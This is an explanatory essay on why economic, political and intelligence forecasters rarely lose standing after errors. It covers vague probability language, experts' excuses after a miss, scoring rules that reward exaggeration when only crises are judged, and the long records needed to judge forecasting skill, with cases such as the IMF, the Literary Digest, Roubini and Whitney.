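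This reasoning is partly sound. If a hundred competent people with different methods all miss an event, it was probably hard to foresee. But forecasters who use the same data and models, and read one another's forecasts, don't provide a hundred independent tests. Pilmis reports that forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey cited the similarity of their information to explain their errors. That similarity should make a unanimous miss a weaker excuse.

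Pilmis, in *Escaping the Reality Test*, compares forecasters with the magicians studied by the French sociologists Henri Hubert and Marcel Mauss. Both are trained and follow set procedures, which helps them stay credible when results disappoint. Allen (2019), in a review of *Uncertain Futures*, notes Pilmis's finding that forecasters would rather be judged by their peers than have their accuracy measured. Allen adds that young economists have a career motive for keeping the models that central banks and governments use, because they have spent years mastering them.

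Official forecasters may also share responsibility with the people who use their work. Reichmann's *Social Interaction, Emotion, and Economic Forecasting* describes how economic institutes discuss draft forecasts with ministries, unions and business groups before publication. The institutes gained useful information from these consultations, and Reichmann found no evidence that politicians could simply order a forecast they liked. But the consultations also help to justify a forecast that turns out wrong, and officials who contributed to it can't easily complain about it.

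Errors can still harm forecasters. Pilmis points out that forecasters compete for clients, who can turn to a rival after a mistake, and cites the historian Walter Friedman's finding that the crash of 1929 changed the standing of American forecasters. Public bodies also do not seem especially slow to change their forecasts. In Pilmis's later chapter, *The Dynamics of Expectations*, institutions such as the IMF made larger revisions than private banks did, contrary to what forecasters had said in interviews.

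### Institutions that do more than forecast

The IMF's standing hardly depends on its forecasts. In April 2007 its *World Economic Outlook* described the risks to the world economy as less threatening than six months earlier. The financial crisis began that summer. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed the failure to warn of it on groupthink and a general belief that a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely. Many staff told the evaluators they had worried about the consequences of contradicting their supervisors or member governments. Raghuram Rajan had warned in 2005, while he was the IMF's chief economist, that financial innovation was making the system riskier, but his warning had little influence on the IMF's main publications.

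This is the most direct evidence that career worries kept warnings from being heard, because it comes from the staff themselves. It does not show how many of them had a warning to give. People asked about a famous failure may also remember more doubts than they had at the time.

The IMF came out of the crisis much larger, even though the crisis was its worst forecasting miss. In early 2008, after years of mostly good forecasts, it was cutting several hundred jobs because few countries wanted its loans and its income had fallen. In April 2009, G20 leaders agreed to treble its lending resources to $750 billion.

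The G20 leaders, however, kept the IMF because they needed an organisation that could lend to countries in trouble, and the crisis made such a lender more valuable whether or not its economists had predicted it. The IMF also collects statistics and advises governments. Keeping it was reasonable, and so was continuing to read its forecasts, since private forecasters had done no better. But its role as a lender is no reason to trust its next forecast, and the IMF's name on a forecast does not guarantee accuracy.

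The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of politicians and executives in Davos, relies even less on forecasting. Its *Global Risks Report* of January 2020 asked several hundred experts and decision-makers to rate risks over the next ten years. The five risks they rated most likely were all environmental. Infectious disease ranked tenth for impact and was not in the top ten for likelihood. Within two months, the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. A year later, respondents ranked infectious disease first for impact.

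This miss is easy to exaggerate, because the respondents ranked risks without giving probabilities, and a risk outside the top ten can still be fairly likely over ten years. The Forum had also co-hosted an exercise in October 2019 that simulated a pandemic. But the ranking gave readers little reason to prepare for one, and its rapid change a year later suggests that respondents were reacting to the news. Politicians and executives go to Davos to meet one another, so the miss gave them no reason to stop going.

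### Intelligence agencies and alternating blame

Intelligence agencies rarely escape blame for their errors. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how critics attacked the American agencies for missing connections in the evidence and failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for drawing too many connections and overstating the evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

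An agency can respond to complaints about missed attacks or false alarms without getting any better at forecasting. Suppose it detects half of all real threats and raises a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases. After missing an attack, it decides to issue warnings on weaker evidence. If the evidence for real threats and for harmless cases follows two bell curves one standard deviation apart, the agency could now detect 84% of threats, but it would raise a false alarm in half of all harmless cases. Its analysts are as good as before at telling a threat from a harmless case. When critics tire of the false alarms, the agency requires stronger evidence again and becomes more likely to miss the next attack.

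A record of many forecasts would show whether an agency had become more accurate or had only moved its threshold. But agencies that expect blame either way have little reason to keep one. As Tetlock and Mellers put it, "Better to reduce than to increase the targets for the second-guessers". Tetlock and Mellers expect this kind of accountability to produce defensive bureaucracies that do little to improve accuracy. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate the agencies are or how much better they could be, so any estimate of the harm from the blame cycle is a guess.

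Outsiders can also misjudge a good warning. If intelligence agencies had known enough to predict the 11 September attacks, they could have prevented them, and the warning might then have looked like a false alarm.

### A forecaster that lost its audience

The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, is the standard example of a forecaster ruined by an error. Its postal polls had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election from 1920 to 1932. In 1936 it sent out about 10 million ballots, and the roughly 2.4 million that came back pointed to a comfortable victory for Alf Landon over President Roosevelt. Roosevelt won about 61% of the vote and all but two states. The owners sold the magazine in 1937, and it closed in 1938.

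The *Digest* lacked the protections that helped economists in 2008, because its error was clear within days and other pollsters had avoided it. George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley had all used much smaller but better-chosen samples and predicted that Roosevelt would win, so people who wanted a more accurate pollster had alternatives. Gallup had announced months before the election that the *Digest* would get it wrong.

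The poll was probably not the only cause of the closure, though. The *Digest* had been losing readers to newer magazines such as *Time* since its peak in the 1920s, and the poll's failure probably hastened that decline. The *Digest* was also a general news magazine, and few people can have subscribed only for a poll held every four years.

Twelve years later, in 1948, Gallup, Roper and Crossley all wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat President Truman. All three stayed in business, as reputational herding would predict, since they were wrong together. But their errors were also smaller. Gallup underestimated Truman's share of the vote by about 5 percentage points, whereas the *Digest* had underestimated Roosevelt's by about 20.

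## The view that forecasts are worded so that no event can refute them

The *Literary Digest* predicted the winner of an election with a fixed date, so its readers knew within days that it was wrong. Many forecasts are too vague for readers to prove wrong. According to Priceonomics, Tetlock complains that pundits use "vague verbiage to disguise their prediction", especially the word "could", which lets them deny afterwards that they predicted anything.

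### How wording prevents resolution

Almost any warning is hard to refute if it leaves out the date. If the chance of a recession is 12% every year, regardless of what happened the year before, someone who warns that "a recession is coming" has a 72% chance of being right within ten years and a 92% chance within twenty.

Leaving out the number has a similar effect. "Growth will disappoint" fits growth of 1% as well as a fall of 3%. Even a forecast with a number may be hard to refute. *On the Accuracy*, an article about CIA estimates, gives the example of an estimate of 500 that turns out to be too low. If the true figure were only slightly higher, the error would hardly matter, but it is unclear how much higher it must be before the estimate is wrong. Giving a range with a probability, such as a 90% chance that the figure is between 450 and 550, solves this.

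Undefined outcomes also leave room for argument, as the two definitions of recession did in 2001, and so do unstated conditions. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* includes an example from Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner. The Roman physician Galen wrote that everyone who drank a certain treatment recovered, except those it did not help, who all died, so "it fails only in incurable cases". The post adds that there is probably more to the story, but the quoted claim gives no way to tell which cases are incurable until the treatment fails.

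Forecasters can also describe so many scenarios that one of them is bound to fit. Probabilities would prevent this, because they have to add up to 100%, but people find it hard to make them do so. Collins describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities added up to 100% when the question was simple, but to 158% on average, and 209% among foxes, when he split it into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. Each scenario seemed plausible by itself, so readers who see a list of scenarios without probabilities may well overrate them too.

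### What readers think "could" means

Forecasters sometimes use vague wording without meaning to. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent had meant about 65%, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed.

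No attack came, so a board member who meant 20% would get a Brier score of 0.04 and one who meant 80% would get 0.64, although both had approved the same sentence.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, then drew up a five-step scale: almost certain (93%), probable (75%), about even (50%), probably not (30%) and almost certainly not (7%). Each percentage had a margin of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible", "could", "may" and "might" for events whose odds the analyst could not estimate, and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility".

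The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* gives survey results on how analysts and policy readers understood such words. The table compares the policy readers' answers with Kent's scale.

| Expression | Odds Kent intended | Policy readers' most common answer | Policy readers within 10 points of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | about 93% | 80% | 81% |
| Believe | about 75% | 70% | 54% |
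| Unlikely | about 30% | 20% | 79% |
| Might | none | 50% | 59% |
| Could | none | 50% | 56% |
| Serious possibility | ruled out | 70% | 55% |

Readers most often took "could" to mean a 50% chance, although Kent did not intend it to express a probability. If television viewers hear the word the same way, a pundit who says markets "could" crash gets the attention that a 50% forecast would deserve, without making one.

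Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought his scale gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway, and Kent admitted this was true. A separate glossary doesn't solve the problem, because people often ignore it (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). Putting numbers in the text works better. In an experiment reported in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, 1,202 people read an intelligence assessment. Their interpretations matched the official meaning significantly better when the assessment gave numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when it gave words alone.

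Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

### Rewriting a vague forecast

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people could monitor a prediction by the Russian president, Vladimir Putin: "Whoever dominates artificial intelligence this century will dominate the world." Nobody could score it in that form. A resolvable version, with invented figures, might be:

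*If American companies made at least eight of the top ten AI models on a ranking chosen today, as it stands on 31 December 2030, there is a 60% chance that America's share of world GDP will be at least 3 percentage points higher in 2040 than in 2030, according to the IMF. Otherwise the chance is 20%.*

| Original wording | Replacement | What the change exposes |
|---|---|---|
| "dominates artificial intelligence" | Eight of the top ten models | Whether a country led in AI before it gained power. Without a test, people could call whichever country came out on top the leader in AI |
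| "this century" | 2030 and 2040 | A miss, while the forecaster is still around to answer for it |
| "will" | 60% | How sure the forecaster is |
| "dominate the world" | A share of GDP 3 points higher | How large an advantage the forecaster expects |
| No comparison | 20% otherwise | How much the forecaster thinks AI matters. America might have gained ground anyway |

The new version is narrower than the original. Putin may have been thinking of military power, which a share of GDP does not measure, and a second question could cover that. But someone who rejects every proposed measure has not made a testable claim.

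Vague wording helps explain why pundits survive their errors, but it can't explain why economists do. The recession forecasts that An and colleagues studied gave growth figures for named countries and years, so anyone could see they were wrong. Tetlock's experts also answered precise questions with fixed outcomes, and many still found reasons not to count their misses.

### The defences experts use after a miss

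Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven such defences, which CXO Advisory describes as ways for experts to justify the thinking behind bad forecasts. Each can be reasonable, but only if the forecaster said the right thing beforehand.

| Defence | What the forecaster must have said beforehand |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | What the conditions were, in terms that others can check |
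| An outside shock intervened | Which shocks the forecast excluded |
| It almost happened | What would count as close, such as a share of the vote |
| The timing was off | Probabilities for several dates |
| Politics is too unpredictable | That the forecast was little better than the base rate |
| It was the right mistake to make | Which error would be more costly, separately from the probability |
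| Something unlikely happened | A probability that left real room for it |

Tetlock found that experts accepted these arguments more readily after misses than after hits. They often said that an event they had predicted almost happened, but Collins notes that almost nobody made the same allowance for others whose predictions had failed. Many also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Some who began the study confident in their forecasting ended it sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting.

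Experts who were right had no reason to look for excuses, so the fact that experts who were wrong made them more often doesn't prove that any particular excuse was false. A fairer test is whether forecasters would accept the same argument when it counts against them.

A conditional forecast is untested if its condition fails. Someone who predicted a recession if interest rates stayed high was neither right nor wrong if rates fell, and can't claim to have been right if a recession came anyway. Forecasters can avoid this problem by also giving the chance that the condition is met and the chance of a recession if it isn't. If rates have a 50% chance of staying high, and the chance of a recession is 80% if they do and 10% if they don't, the overall chance of a recession is 45%. Others can score that forecast whether or not rates stay high.

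The defence that an outside shock caused the miss is weaker, because an ordinary growth forecast is wrong if a recession happens, whatever the cause. An economist who forecast growth in 2020 can blame the pandemic only if the forecast made an exception for pandemics.

Near misses are sometimes informative. In Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence, the separatists won 49.4% of the vote, so someone who had given them a 50% chance had probably judged the situation better than someone who had given them 2%. But a forecaster who had called a separatist win certain would still have been badly wrong. A confident prediction that they would lose also deserves somewhat less credit because the result was so close.

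Being wrong about timing matters less when the forecaster has given a spread of dates. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of recession by 2027 and 50% by 2030 has allowed for a delay, unlike one who predicts a recession only in 2027. Because recessions recur, most of the information in the second forecast is the date. Some hedgehogs told Tetlock that his questions covered too short a period to reveal the trends they saw. He replied that their political views differed so much that only a few of them could be right about the long run.

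Politics may be unpredictable, but that is a reason to stay close to the base rate from the start. Unpredictability also doesn't explain why simple extrapolation beat the experts on the same questions.

Forecasters who use the right-mistake defence confuse a probability with a decision. Suppose preparing for a crisis costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $10 million if the crisis comes. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crisis is above 10%, so a forecaster who puts the chance at 15% should recommend preparing but still report 15%. When Tetlock adjusted his scores to allow for near misses and for mistakes on the safe side, hedgehogs still did worse than foxes.

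Forecasters can often fairly blame bad luck for a single miss, because an event can happen without refuting a forecast that gave it a 20% chance. But they can't fairly blame luck for a whole record as overconfident as that of Tetlock's experts.

A wrong forecast can also be a reasonable reading of the evidence. The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded that this was true of American intelligence agencies' belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He also found "not only errors but correctable ones", according to the passage from *Superforecasting* quoted in Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*. Correcting those errors would have made the agencies less certain, which matters when a government is deciding whether to go to war.

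### When Prophecy Fails

Writers who want to show that failure strengthens belief usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three psychologists and their paid observers secretly joined a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from aliens. Martin made a forecast that events could clearly refute, predicting that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers.

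No saucers came, and early that morning Martin announced that, according to a new message, the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the three psychologists, committed members then believed more firmly than before and began to seek converts, although they had previously avoided publicity. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the evidence. People who have given up too much to abandon a belief may reduce the discomfort by persuading others to share it.

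In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is largely false. The group had sought followers long before the deadline. Martin's follower Charles Laughead, a physician, had sent a warning to more than 50 editors and publishers. Festinger and his coauthors thought that none had printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September. The researchers' own notes also describe Martin saying that her job until the flood was to gather recruits.

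The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens.

The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers, but Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of her teachings.

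Kelly's evidence is strong against the claim that the prophecy's failure turned a secretive group into a recruiting one, but weaker on what members privately believed. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian formally recanted. Martin's remark also sounds more like another defence than a confession, since she changed the meaning of the prediction after it failed. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief in *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure, and that flaws in the study do less damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance than Kelly thinks. Gulyas was commenting on Kelly's paper, which argues that by the book's own standard only belief in the specific prophecy counts.

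Studies of other groups give little support to the idea that failure increases recruiting. Kelly cites research on Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, none of which found an increase and some of which found a decline. It is less clear whether groups usually survive. A 1999 review by Lorne Dawson, which Aphelis quotes in *If six o'clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*, concluded that many do, though for more complicated reasons than Festinger gave. In another article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that the most common outcome is collapse, and that researchers have overlooked this because surviving groups are easier to find. Groups that draw their prophecies from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, do better than those that rely on a leader's revelations.

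The part of the original claim that holds up is that people can give up a failed prediction and keep the beliefs that produced it. Tetlock became interested in expert judgment after seeing this at the end of the Cold War, when conservatives and liberals alike fitted the Soviet Union's collapse to their existing ideas, though neither had foreseen how it would happen. His later data are better evidence than the flood case on whether failure can strengthen belief. Most experts who were wrong moved towards the evidence, though by less than they should have. In some exercises, however, hedgehogs moved away from it.

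## The view that one missed crisis says little about skill

A forecaster who gave a crisis a 20% chance can fairly say that one crisis does not refute the forecast. Statisticians have also argued that judging forecasters only by how they did in a crisis can make the best look bad and some of the worst look good. A single crisis also provides so little information that it can take more than a century to tell two reasonable forecasters apart.

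### The forecaster's dilemma

People mostly judge forecasts after something has gone badly wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) lists headlines from after the financial crisis, such as "He told us so" and "How did economists get it so wrong?" It points out that anyone judged only after disasters does well by always predicting disaster. The dilemma is that an honest forecaster will then look worse than one who exaggerates.

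They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a foreseeable part, which accounted for a third of the variation, and an unforeseeable part. The ideal forecaster knew the foreseeable part and announced it. A second forecaster had no information and always announced the long-run average of zero. A third added 2.5 to the ideal forecast, a huge exaggeration given that only one outcome in 20 was above 1.64.

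| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Ideal plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The exaggerated forecast was by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. Outcomes usually reach the top 5% partly through unforeseeable luck, so even an ideal forecast tends to be too low for them. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the exaggerated forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

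The problem arises only when events are hard to predict. If forecasters could foresee three quarters of the variation, the ideal forecast for an outcome of 2 would be 0.5 too low on average and the exaggerated forecast 2.0 too high, so the better forecaster would also look better. Recessions seem hard to predict a year ahead, given how rarely anyone has done it.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes a supermarket that forecasts the day's sales of 10,000 different items. For every item that sells nothing, the forecast was too high, because expected sales can't be below zero. A manager who looks only at the unsold items will conclude that the forecaster is too optimistic, even if the forecasts were perfect. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. The manager should check whether all the items with expected sales of five sold five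 on average. Likewise, someone evaluating an economist should check whether a crisis came in about a tenth of the years in which the economist gave it a 10% chance.

The choice of cases also changes the ranking of real forecasts. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI weather models with a physics-based model from the European weather centre on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. When they scored only the records that occurred, the physics-based model generally came first. When they also counted false alarms, the AI models did better at longer lead times. The physics-based model missed 47% of heat records, while Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73%. But 65% of the heat records that the physics-based model forecast did not happen, compared with 29% of Aurora's.

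The four models' forecasts were about equally informative about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted them. The score that favoured the AI models penalised a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, so a city that would rather have false alarms than an unexpected heatwave might still prefer the physics-based model.

### Why counting only the crises breaks a proper score

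The Brier score rewards honesty only if the judge counts quiet years as well as crises. A forecaster who believes the probability of a crisis is p and announces q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², where lower is better. The first term comes from crises and the second from quiet years. If the judge looks only at crises, only the first term remains, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing 100%, whatever they believe.

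Giving crises extra weight causes a milder version of the same problem. If a crisis counts ten times as much as a quiet year, a forecaster who believes the probability of a crisis is p does best by announcing 10p / (10p + 1 − p). A forecaster who believes 5% should then announce 34%. Lerch and colleagues explain that when a judge multiplies any proper scoring rule by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best by distorting the forecast with the same weight.

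People still have good reason to care more about crises than about ordinary years. Weighted scoring rules allow for this by weighting part of the forecast instead of the outcome. For economic growth, a judge could score only the stated chances that output will fall by more than 2%, more than 3% and so on, and ignore how the forecaster divides the remaining probability between slow and fast growth. The judge would score those chances every year, so a forecaster who always predicted disaster would lose points in years of growth.

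With one such rule, where lower scores are better, the ideal forecaster in Lerch and colleagues' simulation scored 0.018, the forecaster with no information 0.019, and the exaggerating forecaster 0.575. The rule therefore penalized exaggeration heavily but barely rewarded real knowledge. Weighted rules remove the reward for exaggerating, but they were generally no better than the ordinary log score at identifying the more accurate of two forecasts, and they can't extract more information from a few extreme events.

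### Twenty years with one crisis

Suppose a country has one crisis in 20 years, and three forecasters each give the same probability every year.

| Yearly forecast | Brier score in the crisis year | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0475 | −0.20 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.05 | minus infinity |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.61 | −1.54 |

The forecaster who always says 80% gets a Brier score of 0.64 in each of the 19 quiet years and 0.04 in the crisis year. The total is 12.2, an average of 0.61 a year, which is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But journalists looking for an expert in the crisis year would probably call this forecaster first.

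The other two have nearly the same Brier score, although one of them gave zero probability to something that happened. The log score gives that forecaster minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

The log score is a better guide for anyone deciding whether to prepare for a crisis, because a forecast of 5% justifies some spending on insurance and a forecast of 0% justifies none. But the log score is so severe that one careless zero on a trivial question would ruin an otherwise excellent record. Both scores treat every crisis as equally bad, which is part of why the writer Nassim Taleb objects to scoring yes-or-no forecasts.

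None of the three forecasters showed any ability to tell when the crisis would come. The 5% forecaster did best because 5% happened to match the frequency over those 20 years. If there had been no crisis, a forecast of 0% would have had a perfect score.

### How long a record has to be

The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability another forecaster gave to it. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 10% every year. One forecaster correctly says 10% and another says 5%.

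1. In a crisis year, the first forecaster made the outcome 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 times as probable as the second did.
2. In a quiet year, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.947, which slightly favours the second forecaster.
3. The ratios for separate years multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. These are 0.693 for a crisis year and −0.054 for a quiet one.
4. One year in ten is a crisis year, so the average gain per year is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 = 0.0207.
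5. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster require a total of ln 20, or about 3.00. At 0.0207 a year, this takes about 145 years.

A crisis therefore only doubles the odds in favour of the better forecaster, and 13 quiet years cancel that out. Even 145 years might not be enough to identify the better forecaster. The expected number of crises in that time is 14 or 15, but there is a 13% chance of 10 or fewer, in which case the record would favour the worse forecaster.

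A better score would not make this much faster. The running total in the calculation is the difference between the two forecasters' log scores. Lerch and colleagues note that, by a standard result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of the same record with the same false-positive risk is better than one based on this difference at detecting which of two forecasts is true.

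The wait is shorter when forecasters disagree more. Telling a forecaster who says 10% from one who says 1% takes about 21 years on average. The wait is also shorter when one forecaster can tell dangerous years from safe ones. Suppose the risk is 40% in one year out of five and 2.5% in the others, for an average of 10%. It would take about 31 years for the evidence to favor a forecaster who knows which years are which by 20 to 1 over one who always says 10%. That is still most of a career, and it assumes the forecaster's skill never changes.

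### When a correct call is a bad sign

If missing one crisis is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, predicting one might be too. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can even be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the forecasts of professional economists. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, the reasoning is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a striking piece of evidence predict them more often, so they are more likely to get one right.

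Suppose a country has 5 crises in 100 years. A warning sign, such as rapidly rising house prices, appears before 3 of them and also before 19 of the 95 quiet years. When the sign appears, the chance of a crisis is 3 in 22, or 14%. A careful forecaster raises the stated probability to 14% but still expects no crisis, and so is wrong in 5 years out of 100. An impulsive forecaster predicts a crisis whenever the sign appears. That forecaster correctly predicts 3 crises but misses 2 and raises 19 false alarms, and so is wrong in 21 years. If these are the only two kinds of forecaster, only impulsive ones ever predict a crisis correctly.

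The conclusion changes if some forecasters know more than others. Suppose a third forecaster has a better warning sign, which appears before the same 3 crises but only 1 quiet year. This forecaster should predict a crisis whenever the sign appears, and will be wrong in only 3 years out of 100. A correct crisis prediction could then come from the best forecaster or one of the worst, and we could tell which by checking their false alarms. Denrell and Fang's argument is therefore strongest when nobody has a sign this reliable, or when overreaction is much more common than inside knowledge.

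Their field data came from a *Wall Street Journal* survey that asks about 50 economists for forecasts every six months. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they used surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 and defined an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. Denrell said in a 2013 interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts.

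One of the survey's winners, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most economists expected it to be low. He credited the forecast to a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The study is limited evidence about crises. A critic on the investment site Daily Speculations objected that three years is a short period and that the measure of accuracy was unusual. The United States had no recession in those years, and the threshold for an extreme outcome was low. If the average inflation forecast was 2.5%, inflation of 3% would have counted. Economists whose forecasts are further from the average will tend to have both more correct extreme forecasts and larger errors, so part of the result follows from how the study measured the two.

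Denrell nevertheless told the interviewer that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all", and that even two such successes are probably a fluke. The data support the weaker claim that bold economists in this survey were not better forecasters whose skill their colleagues had overlooked.

The same reasoning can excuse people who fail to foresee a technological change. *Predicting a hit*, a summary of the research, notes that few new technologies transform an industry, so a company that bets against one may have judged the evidence well even if the technology later succeeds. But this excuse weakens as evidence for the technology builds up, because the base rate is only a starting point for a forecast.

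### What Roubini and Whitney predicted next

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, became famous as "Dr Doom" for predicting the financial crisis of 2008. In a speech at the IMF in 2006, he warned that a collapse in American housing would spread through the financial system. FT Alphaville praised the speech for its reasoning and argued that it would have been useful even if the recession had been milder. But Crossing Wall Street's *The Prime of Mr. Nouriel Roubini* quotes the economist Nariman Behravesh, who said that Roubini had been telling a gloomy story for ten years and "eventually something was going to be right".

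Roubini's later forecasts were mixed. In October 2010 he put the chance of a second American recession at 40%, and none came. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is mediocre. He was much more definite in September 2022. Bloomberg's *“Dr. Doom” Roubini Expects a ‘Long, Ugly’ Recession and Stocks Sinking 40%* (2022) reported that he expected a recession to start at the end of that year and possibly last through 2023, and the S&P 500 to fall by up to 40%. The United States avoided a recession. The index fell by at most about 25% from its January peak, and ended 2023 more than a fifth higher than when he spoke.

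*Doomster in Chief* (Advisor Perspectives, autumn 2022), a review of Nouriel Roubini's book, noted that he gave 11 reasons to expect global stagflation and none to doubt it. But he has not always been pessimistic. In 2025 he correctly rejected predictions that American tariffs would cause a recession, and in 2026 he was forecasting American growth of close to 4% by the end of the decade. His website calls him "Dr. Realist" and lists his successful predictions, including the one about tariffs, but does not include the 2022 recession call.

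Roubini's famous prediction of the 2008 crisis is weaker evidence of skill once his forecast of a 2023 recession, which did not happen, is counted too. Suppose he gave each event an 80% chance, while a typical rival gave the crisis 20% and the recession 50%. The crisis favours Roubini by 4 to 1. The missing recession favours the rival by 2.5 to 1, because the rival gave a 50% chance of no recession and Roubini gave 20%. Together they favour Roubini by 1.6 to 1. These probabilities are invented, because he did not attach a number to either call, but the result would be modest for most plausible figures.

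Meredith Whitney, a banking analyst, made her name in 2007 by correctly warning about Citigroup. In December 2010 she told the television programme *60 Minutes* that there could be 50 to 100 sizable defaults on American municipal bonds, which cities and other public bodies issue to borrow money. She said the defaults would amount to "hundreds of billions of dollars". Investors withdrew about $14 billion from municipal bond funds over the next six weeks, as McDonald reported in *Meredith Whitney was right* (2012).

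The base rate of municipal defaults should have made investors doubt Whitney's forecast. The record for a single year was $8.2 billion, in 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010), so even $200 billion would have been 24 times the record. A sceptic quoted in the same article expected $5 billion to $10 billion. InvestmentNews' *Threat of muni mayhem fades* (2012) reported a strategist's estimate that missed payments might rise by up to 15% in 2012, to $2 billion, which implies about $1.7 billion in 2011. Both forecasts were therefore too high, Whitney's by a factor of more than 100.

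By July 2011 Whitney was denying that she had given "a precise estimate over a specific period of time" (Mysak 2011, *Meredith Whitney's muni denial doesn't jibe with what ran on 60 Minutes*). The financial commentator Henry Blodget, quoted by FT Alphaville, offered a better defence. He argued that, right or wrong, her prediction had made the whole country aware that towns and states were short of money. That may be true, but it shows her value as a campaigner rather than as a forecaster.

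These two cases do not prove Denrell and Fang's claim. Anyone who picks forecasters for one spectacular success should expect their later forecasts to look worse, even if the forecasters are quite good. The later misses should be judged as leniently as other economists' failure to foresee 2008. Whitney's miss is harder to excuse because it was so large, while many economists partly shared Roubini's error in 2022.

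### What the defence does not excuse

The argument that one event proves little holds only if the forecaster gave that event a reasonable chance. The professional forecasters who put the chance of so severe a slump at 1 in 500 in late 2007 gave it a probability 50 times lower than someone who said 10%. The slump alone therefore favors the 10% forecast by 50 to 1, which passes the 20 to 1 threshold, and the ratio would still pass if eight quiet years had come first.

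The defence is also weaker for economists as a group than for any one of them. An economist who forecasts one country for 30 years has a short record, but An and colleagues' data on recessions cover 1,306 country-years, nine times the 145 in the calculation above. Recessions often hit many countries at once, so the country-years aren't independent. But even if each provided only a tenth as much information as an independent one, the sample would be equivalent to about 130 independent country-years. The profession's poor record at predicting recessions a year ahead is therefore unlikely to be bad luck.

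Forecasters can also shorten the wait by covering several hazards. Someone who gave yearly probabilities for 20 unrelated dangers, such as bank failures, coups and epidemics, would gather 145 years' worth of evidence in a little over seven years. But skill at forecasting coups may not carry over to financial crises, and the rarest events would still contribute very little evidence.

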